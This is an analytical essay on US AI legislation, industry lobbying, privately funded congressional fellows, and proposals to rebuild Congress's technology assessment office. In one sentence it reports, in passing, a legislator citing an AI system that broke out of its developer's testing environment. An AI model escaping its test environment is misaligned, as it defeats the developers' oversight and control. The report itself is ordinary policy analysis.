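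According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. States could not add their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, but they would keep their power to protect consumers and children. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), a release from Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the draft. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, also judged the bill an improvement. Outside comments seem to have tightened some parts of the bill, such as the emergency power, and narrowed others.

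The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House science committee did approve a smaller bill by Obernolte in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That bill would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced models. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

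In September, Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating a safety bill in the Senate. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* attributes the talks mainly to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), published late that month, the only AI measure Congress could pass before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

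The strictest proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, also came in September, from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas. It would outlaw AI that surpasses humans and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal department for it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the traits describe products people already use. If so, the bill has the same kind of problem as the cryptocurrency "broker" definition, except that some of its supporters might welcome the wider scope. The bill has not passed. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

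All these bills, like the CLARITY Act, expire when the new Congress begins in January. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects its members to want heavier regulation, which a president who prefers light rules could veto. He writes for the Cato Institute, which favors light regulation.

### Training or party?

Comparing Obernolte and Lieu comes closest to testing whether technical training or party better predicts a legislator's position. Both have computing degrees and represent California, and in 2024 they signed the same report. Obernolte later defended the moratorium and wrote the federal bill, while Lieu became a leader of the Democratic commission that rejected the June draft.

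Among members with technical training, party seems to predict views on preemption better than knowledge does. Bores, a Democrat whose knowledge is similar to Obernolte's, wrote the kind of state law that Obernolte's bill would displace. But party is not a good guide to the views of members without technical training. Trahan, Peters and other Democrats accepted preemption in exchange for federal rules, and a Republican led the Senate vote that saved the state laws. Almost every senator voted the same way, whatever they knew about AI.

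The trained members differ less over what a safety law should contain. Bores and Obernolte both chose the 10^26 threshold, along with published safety plans and quick incident reports. The House science committee accepted an amendment from Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, to Obernolte's bill on the federal testing office by voice vote, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*. Training may help legislators agree on how to regulate, while party and office decide how strictly and at which level of government. Half a dozen people are too few to establish this, and Trahan and Wiener, who lack technical training, chose the same tools.

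Steve Elkins, a Minnesota Democrat with a long career in information technology, told De Jesus that his background had influenced the design of his state's privacy act, the first state privacy law to require companies to keep an inventory of the data they hold. The inventory makes the act's other rules workable, because a company cannot delete data it does not know it has.

### Who informs lawmakers

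Transformer reported that Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $6 million. The totals for Meta and Google include subjects such as competition law and children's safety, so the amount spent on AI alone is unknown. Companies also offer congressional staff briefings on the technology. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative policy group, told Transformer that aides come to him saying, "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. Such aides are likely to adopt the first account of the problem they hear.

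Companies had early access to senators. In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI. The chief executives of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI attended the first, along with civil rights and labor leaders. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a plan that called for $32 billion a year for federal AI research and left regulation mostly to committees. The companies wanted that result, as did many senators who had never met them.

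Relying on one company's advice is also risky because the advice can change. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate panel that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. The technology had not become simpler or safer in that time, but OpenAI had more to lose from delay.

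Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems lawmakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, often through funding, and nine mentioned control of information. Their main worry was that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. This closely matches the idea of industry framing, but it is evidence of what informed observers believe. The study did not trace any provision of a law to a company, and a different 17 people might have worried more about safety groups.

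AI safety groups brief lawmakers and have helped write bills. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) describes how ControlAI, a British group that warns of human extinction from AI, wrote to British parliamentarians without an introduction and met more than 70 of them. By the group's estimate, 80 to 85 percent were only somewhat familiar with AI. More than 100 parliamentarians later backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The group chose whom to write to, and those who agreed to meet were probably already curious, so the briefings may have identified existing supporters more often than they persuaded new ones. Zelizer's experiments found much the same about briefings on veterans' bills.

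Vivid incidents can interest members of Congress as well as state legislators. When the FRONTIER Act came out, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of its sponsors, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

### Lawmakers who do not use AI

In September 2026 more than two dozen members of Congress and governors told Otterbein and colleagues that they had never or hardly ever used AI. They included Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee ("Heavens no"), and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that is considering the FRONTIER Act. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, said she needed a "primer on AI". But John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, said he used it for everything, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, went back to university in his seventies for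 a master's degree in machine learning. The reporters did not give the number of people they asked, so their article can't be used to estimate how many legislators and governors don't use AI.

Pallone answered the criticism through a spokesperson, saying that nobody needs to take heroin to know that the law should regulate it. He has a point about the direction of regulation, since a legislator can decide from other people's evidence that a product is dangerous. But drug laws depend on chemists to define each substance, and an AI bill needs similar help with its definitions. Using a chatbot would not provide that help, because a person can talk to one every day without learning what 10^26 operations means.

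Using AI shows members how capable it has become, which could affect how urgent they consider the subject. One Republican senator thought colleagues' unfamiliarity with AI had helped produce a knee-jerk negative reaction to it. If so, non-users would favor stricter rules. But House Speaker Mike Johnson, who led the House when it voted to suspend state AI laws, said in late 2025 that he did not think he had ever used AI. Beyer, one of the best-informed members, told the Associated Press in 2024 that he tended to be an optimist about AI but took its "deeper existential risks" seriously.

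The Senate allows its members to use only the most basic AI tools, according to Here & Now's *Congress wants to regulate AI. But lawmakers can barely use it* (2026). A legislature has good reason to keep confidential documents out of a company's systems, but a senator who wants to see what the newest models can do may then depend on a demonstration by the company that sells them.

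## Rebuilding technical staff in legislatures, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, members of Congress have had more people inside government to ask about technology. That year the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which now does much of the work that the Office of Technology Assessment did until 1995. But Congress still employs few technical specialists in the offices where aides write bills, and outside organizations pay some of the specialists who work there.

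### The accountability office's team

GAO had been building up its science and technology work since 2002, so its new technology assessment team started with physicists, chemists, engineers and experienced auditors already on staff (GAO, 2019). The agency planned to spend $15 million on the team in 2020 and to expand it from 49 people to 70 by the end of 2019, according to Nextgov's *GAO Will Pour $15 Million Into New Tech Assessment Office in 2020* (2019). GAO thought the team might later grow to 140.

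Published figures for the team's size range from "over 100" to 175, mostly because they come from different years. GAO (2022) counted 116 people in 2021 and 129 in July 2022, and expected 149 that September and 165 in 2023. Washington Monthly reported 150 in April 2023, which suggests that hiring was a little behind GAO's forecast. GAO later projected 175 for 2025. The Foundation for American Innovation's "over 100" and a similar figure in Transformer are correct but out of date.

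The 175 was a projection, and GAO has since lost staff. Brown (2026), the agency's acting head, told senators in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* that its funding had been flat since fiscal 2024. Her request for 2027 would leave it with 10.2 percent fewer staff than at the end of fiscal 2024. She gave no figure for the technology team, but a proportional cut would leave it with just under 160 people, so a range of 150 to 175 is reasonable. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49 percent cut to GAO's budget, as Duffany (2025) reported in *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, written for a group that wants the old office back. Congress ended up keeping the budget level.

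GAO had $903 million for 3,353 full-time staff in fiscal 2026, or about $269,000 a person, including offices and computers. At that rate, the team costs an estimated $40 million to $47 million a year, about as much as the old office's last budget in today's money.

By mid-2022 the GAO team had published 12 full technology assessments, 34 two-page explainers and 28 audit reports, and had worked with 23 committees. Tim Persons, then its chief scientist, wrote in The Hill that it also gave technical advice directly and had trained congressional staff on blockchains. Since 2019 GAO has finished or started 44 assessments, eight of them with AI in the title. None of the titles mentions encryption, online privacy or the blocking of websites, the subjects of some of Congress's longest technology disputes. GAO's assessment of blockchains came out in 2022, after the Senate had passed the faulty definition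 of a cryptocurrency "broker".

It is hard to find a law that the team changed. Washington Monthly counted the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidizes semiconductor factories, as a victory for the team. But the act is mainly a spending law, and many members supported it because of a chip shortage and competition with China. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the old office.

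### Staff, fellows and briefings

Unlike GAO's analysts, a member's own aides can answer a question within the hour and change the text of a bill. But a House member can employ at most 18 permanent staff, who must also deal with constituents and the press, and few of them are technical specialists. Committee aides have more time for legislation, but each works for one party.

Fellowships bring in people with the training that regular staff lack. TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technologies in Congress and federal agencies. Foundations cover most of the cost, including stipends of roughly $100,000 a year, so an office gets an engineer or computer scientist for almost nothing. An earlier program, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), has sent scientists to work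 in Congress since 1973.

Other programs train current staff. Stanford's institute for AI runs a yearly boot camp for congressional aides. The Foundation for American Innovation trains mid-career conservative staff and co-sponsors a program for more senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Companies also give their own briefings.

| Source of advice | Size | Cost to Congress | Speed | Who pays the experts |
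|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's technology team | 150 to 175 people | About $40 million to $47 million a year | Days for a consultation, often a year or more for a full assessment | Congress |
| Personal and committee staff | Thousands, few of them technical | Part of existing budgets | Hours | Congress |
| TechCongress and Horizon fellows | A few dozen at a time | Almost nothing | Hours, for the year or so that a fellow stays | Mostly foundations |
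| University courses | A few days a year | Almost nothing | Fixed dates | Universities and their donors |
| Company briefings | As many as companies want to give | Nothing | Days | Companies with a stake in the law |

The cheaper and faster a source is for Congress, the more likely it is that someone else is paying for it.

### Fellows and their funders

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying the salaries of Horizon fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Critics said the fellows directed lawmakers' attention to catastrophic risks and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also said the foundation's network favored remedies, such as licenses for advanced models, that would help leading companies with ties to it. Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda. That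 December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supported six AI fellows in Senate offices through the AAAS.

A funder can influence the advice legislators receive without telling fellows what to think, by choosing applicants who already share its concerns and will sincerely recommend what it would have recommended. If this happens, the effect on a law's direction depends on the funder. A foundation worried about catastrophe would tend to make AI laws stricter, while AI companies would tend to make them looser. Nobody seems to have measured whether offices with fellows write different bills from similar offices without them, so the criticism is based on who funds the fellows rather than on any observed change in a law.

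Defenders reply that lobbyists would fill the gap if the fellows left. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) calls TechCongress a good start and contrasts it with AI company lobbyists who were offering draft bills to Congress. One draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A fellow could tell a member that warnings available before a model's release would rarely meet that test, which a lobbyist has no reason to mention.

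The reply is partly persuasive, because a fellow takes instructions from the member and can lose the placement for bad work. But a lobbyist has to register and name the client, while colleagues who get advice from a fellow may not know who pays the stipend. Legislators can discount advice only if they know about the adviser's bias, so offices could fix much of the problem by disclosing each fellow's funders.

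Congress could also pay these people itself, an option the comparison with lobbyists leaves out. Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships are broadly good, especially when fellows stay in government afterward, but he asked Transformer why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself".

### Parliamentary offices in Europe

Several European parliaments kept their technology offices while Congress had none. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, has had one since 1990. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology run it under contract for roughly €2 million a year, and the Bundestag's research committee chooses the subjects, usually by agreement among the parties. The office published a study of ChatGPT within about six months of its release. A full assessment by Congress's former office took about three times as long.

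Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology dates from 1989 and is best known for four-page briefings that summarize the research on a subject without recommending a policy. Doctoral students write many of them during placements of about three months, paid for by research councils and learned societies. These students are outside-funded fellows too, but they write for all members of both chambers, and outside experts review and permanent staff edit the drafts. A funder would find it much harder to influence a particular bill there than through a fellow in one senator's office.

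Since 1987, the European Parliament has had a panel of members that chooses subjects and hires outside researchers to study them. The panel's staff belong to the research service that studied the proposal to scan private messages. Parliament's position later agreed with much of that study, but the committee had asked for it because many members already doubted the proposal, so it is unclear how many members' views the study changed.

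These offices are small and have survived for more than thirty years, which suggests that a modest budget and a narrow task help an office last. Their parliaments have still had the same disputes as Congress. Britain's Parliament had its office when it passed the Online Safety Act, which included a power to order the use of scanning technology that did not exist.

### The bill of October 2026

On October 29, 2026, five members of the House introduced a bill to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment as the Congressional Office of Technology. They were the Democrats Mark Takano of California, Sean Casten and Bill Foster of Illinois, and Don Beyer of Virginia, and the Republican Jay Obernolte of California. Most of them already know some science or computing. Casten, who ran energy companies, explained in Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan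 Coalition* (2026) that he still wanted help because he trusted himself to judge an energy technology but could not claim the same expertise on cybersecurity or on gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population. The molecular biologists at Asilomar similarly lacked expertise in epidemics.

The bill would require the office to answer members' questions within two weeks, according to Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*. The office would also report on important trends in science and technology. Scientists and engineers could join its staff for up to a year while on leave from universities, companies or research groups. Both parties would help govern the office, which would produce long studies as well as quick answers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office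 of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*.

Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment but never repealed the 1972 law that created it, so members could reopen it through a spending bill. House Democrats proposed $6 million for this in 2019 (Cahlink, 2019, *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*), but the final spending law left the money out. In May 2025, campaigners asked House appropriators to fund the office again, in a letter published by the Center for Study of Responsive Law (2025).

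Bills to reform the office have done no better. In September 2019, Sen. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced one with Takano, Foster and Sen. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat (Tillis, 2019). The American Institute of Physics's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* lists 31 Democratic co-sponsors and no Republicans for a 2022 version, and 11 Democrats, no Republicans and no action after introduction for the 2023 version. Obernolte's support makes the 2026 bill bipartisan again, but the bill specifies no funding. Like the AI bills, it will expire in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

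In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an advisory body that Congress created, published draft legislation for a different plan. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create a Congressional Science and Technology Advisor, who would come from GAO's technology team or the Congressional Research Service and build on the work of both. The adviser's office would answer requests from any member, help committees hire their own specialists and hold monthly briefings with "contributions from leaders in technology industries".

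### What a new office would cost

The old office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, who has argued for rebuilding it since 2018, told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. He also said it would have to suit a Congress in which committees matter less than they did in the 1990s. It would need more staff to serve 535 members than to serve a few dozen committee chairs.

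| Budget | Per member of Congress | Staff it would pay for at GAO's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million (the latest request) | $11,000 | 22 |
| $45 million (the old office, in today's money) | $84,000 | 167 |
| $100 million (Graves's estimate) | $187,000 | 371 |

In *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*, Swagel asked for $76.3 million for the office for fiscal 2027. Its cost estimates affect nearly every major bill, and spending $100 million on technical advice would exceed that request. But Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $48.5 million on federal lobbying in 2025, slightly more than the former Office of Technology Assessment's budget in today's money.

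Each member could instead use $187,000 to hire an experienced technologist, who would know the member's bills and could fix them directly. But 535 separate aides could not convene a panel of outside experts or share one careful study, and many would repeat one another's work. Members could also spend the money on press staff, as they have tended to do with their existing budgets. A shared office prevents that, but its staff are further from the drafting.

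### Who asks, who governs and how fast

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), which four of the five current sponsors introduced, was meant to avoid the old office's mistakes. Any member could request a study, not mainly committee chairs as before, so the office would have more users to defend it. A board would choose among the requests, and the office would try to do equal numbers of studies for each party to keep the majority from using up its time. The board would also hold a yearly meeting at which any member could suggest a subject.

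The bill also dealt with the danger of a takeover, like the one that Republicans accused Edward Kennedy of attempting in 1977. Under the 1972 law, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, who normally both belong to the majority, appoint the twelve members of the board. The 2023 bill would have had the leaders of both parties appoint them jointly. The biotechnology commission's draft has no board. The Speaker and the president pro tempore would choose the adviser from six career employees, which would keep out political friends, but the majority in either chamber could use a single resolution to remove an adviser who embarrassed it.

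The old office listed options and avoided recommendations, which protected it from partisan attack but left some members without a usable answer. The 2023 bill offered a compromise in which a member could name a goal and the office would give objective options for reaching it. The member would make the value judgment, and the analysts would assess what would work. Suppose two members ask about AI models that companies release for anyone to download. One wants to keep such models available, and the other wants to be able to recall them. The office could tell the first how to word an exemption and the second that nobody can reliably recall copies that people have already saved. Both members would get a useful answer without the office recommending whether to regulate.

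The old office was often too slow for members, and even a two-week answer might come too late. Senators released the text of the 2021 infrastructure bill on August 1 and passed it on August 10, so a two-week answer requested on the day of release would have arrived after the vote. The drafters would have had to consult the office while they were still writing the bill in private. The 2023 bill allowed for this by letting staff give technical help on legislation without the board's approval. But the old office had its worst trouble with a paper that skipped the board and the usual panel, so quick answers need some other check. A second analyst could review each one, and the office could label it preliminary and publish a fuller version later.

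Rules on conflicts of interest matter most for staff on leave from other employers. An engineer who comes from a company for a year and then goes back has reason to protect that company, even if nobody asks. The research on lawyers in legislatures found the largest effects among those about to return to practice. The 2023 bill left the rules for such staff to the board. The biotechnology commission's draft would apply existing laws on financial disclosure and on lobbying after government employment to the new office, but it would also let the office use unpaid volunteers, whose employers would presumably keep paying them. A stricter rule would bar staff on leave from working on any bill that affects their employer and publish their names and the work they did. That would keep some of the best-qualified people off the subjects they know best, but an office that let them work on those bills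 could end up framing issues the same way a company briefing would.

Pay determines whether an office can do without such loans. Transformer notes that AI companies offer salaries and stock that no legislature can match. Under the commission's draft, its adviser would earn only a little over $200,000 a year. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the executive branch, hires technical staff under an exemption from the usual civil service pay limits, and Congress could create a similar exemption for a few posts. But most of the errors described in earlier sections could have been found without a leading researcher. Any competent engineer could have told the Senate that a cryptocurrency miner does not have customers' names. Kosar similarly argues that such staff can know much more than the average legislator without being at the cutting edge.

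### A lottery for technical reviews

Congress could test whether technical staff change laws by having them review only a random selection of bills. Zelizer's experiments with veterans bills randomly assigned legislators to briefings. For technology, it would be more useful to randomize bills than legislators, because a technical adviser mostly changes a bill's text.

Suppose an office can review 100 of the 200 technology bills that committees expect to take up. First, an outside panel of engineers and lawyers reads all 200 as introduced and makes a sealed list of every serious technical error in each, such as a definition that covers people who cannot comply. Staff then pair similar bills by committee, subject and the sponsor's party, and toss a coin to decide which bill in each pair the office reviews. After the committees vote, readers who do not know which bills were reviewed check which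 errors remain. The panel then gives its lists to the sponsors of the unreviewed bills, so that no known mistake reaches the floor because of the experiment.

The number of bills a study needs depends on the size of the effect. If sponsors fix a serious error in 20 percent of flawed bills without a review and 40 percent with one, researchers would need about 80 flawed bills in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If a review raises the figure only to 30 percent, they would need about 290 in each group, and collecting that many would take several years in Congress.

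Congress is a poor place to study finished laws because it passes only 2 or 3 percent of its bills. A study of 200 bills would produce about five laws. States pass a far larger share, including about a fifth of their AI bills in 2025, so a joint study of 400 bills across several states could produce about 80.

Researchers should also record whether each accepted correction made the bill stricter, looser or neither, which would test whether legislators' technical ignorance tends to make laws stricter or looser. They should count the sponsors who ignore a review and keep the text from a company or advocacy group.

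The design could understate the benefit of reviews. Advice on one bill can reach the sponsor of another through a shared aide, though putting near-identical bills in the same group would reduce that problem. Sponsors might also write more carefully once they know a review is possible, and the comparison would miss this benefit because it would affect both groups. Party leaders would refuse a lottery for their priorities, so it would have to apply to ordinary bills. An office that receives more requests than it can handle has to turn some away, and a lottery could be a fairer way to choose among those bills. Holding the lottery within each party would also satisfy the 2023 bill's rule on equal treatment.

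### The case against a new office

Supporters of a new office concede that members may not use it, which is the most serious objection. The Federation of American Scientists says that the old office closed for lack of demand. Its analyst Erica Goldman draws on research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that advice influences decisions only if users find it credible, legitimate and relevant to what they are deciding. Efforts to improve one of these usually harm the others. The old office was credible and legitimate but seldom relevant at the right moment. A two-week deadline should make the new one more relevant, but its hurried answers may contain more mistakes.

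GAO's figures don't suggest a large unmet demand for technical assistance. In fiscal 2025 the whole agency assisted members a little over 640 times, and 218 of those cases were about spending law. The remaining 420 or so, on all other subjects, came to less than one per member. Members may have asked so rarely because they did not know they could, saw GAO as an auditor, or had little use for the help.

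Opponents can also say that the new office would duplicate an existing one. The Federation of American Scientists argues that GAO mainly evaluates current programs and that the Congressional Research Service has to cover all subjects quickly, leaving nobody to do work on new technology that is both fast and deep. That description fits GAO as a whole better than its technology team, which writes two-page explainers, gives consultations and produces long assessments with policy options. In 2019 Graves himself told Nextgov that GAO had "overcome the resource hurdle for a tech assessment office". The 2026 bill tells the new office to coordinate with GAO and the research service, but the three agencies would still compete for the same specialists and appropriation. Unless Congress increased its spending on itself, the new office's $100 million, equal to about 12 percent of GAO's current appropriation,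 would have to come from existing legislative budgets.

Some would rather spend the money on software. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps Congress modernize, asked House appropriators to treat AI tools as an investment. A chatbot can explain a cryptographic signature to any aide in seconds, at almost no cost, which may reduce the need for quick answers from experts. It helps less when an aide does not know which question to ask. On AI bills, Congress would also be taking advice from products made by the companies it wants to regulate.

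Members may also expect the office to settle disputes about values or party strategy. Better advice cannot do that, and disappointed members may stop funding the office.

Congress could test demand for technical reviews before it creates an agency. GAO could assign 20 people from its technology team to review draft bills within two weeks for any member who asks, which would cost about $5 million a year at the agency's average cost per employee. Congress would soon know how many members ask. If there were more requests than the staff could handle, choosing among them by lottery would show whether the reviews change anything.
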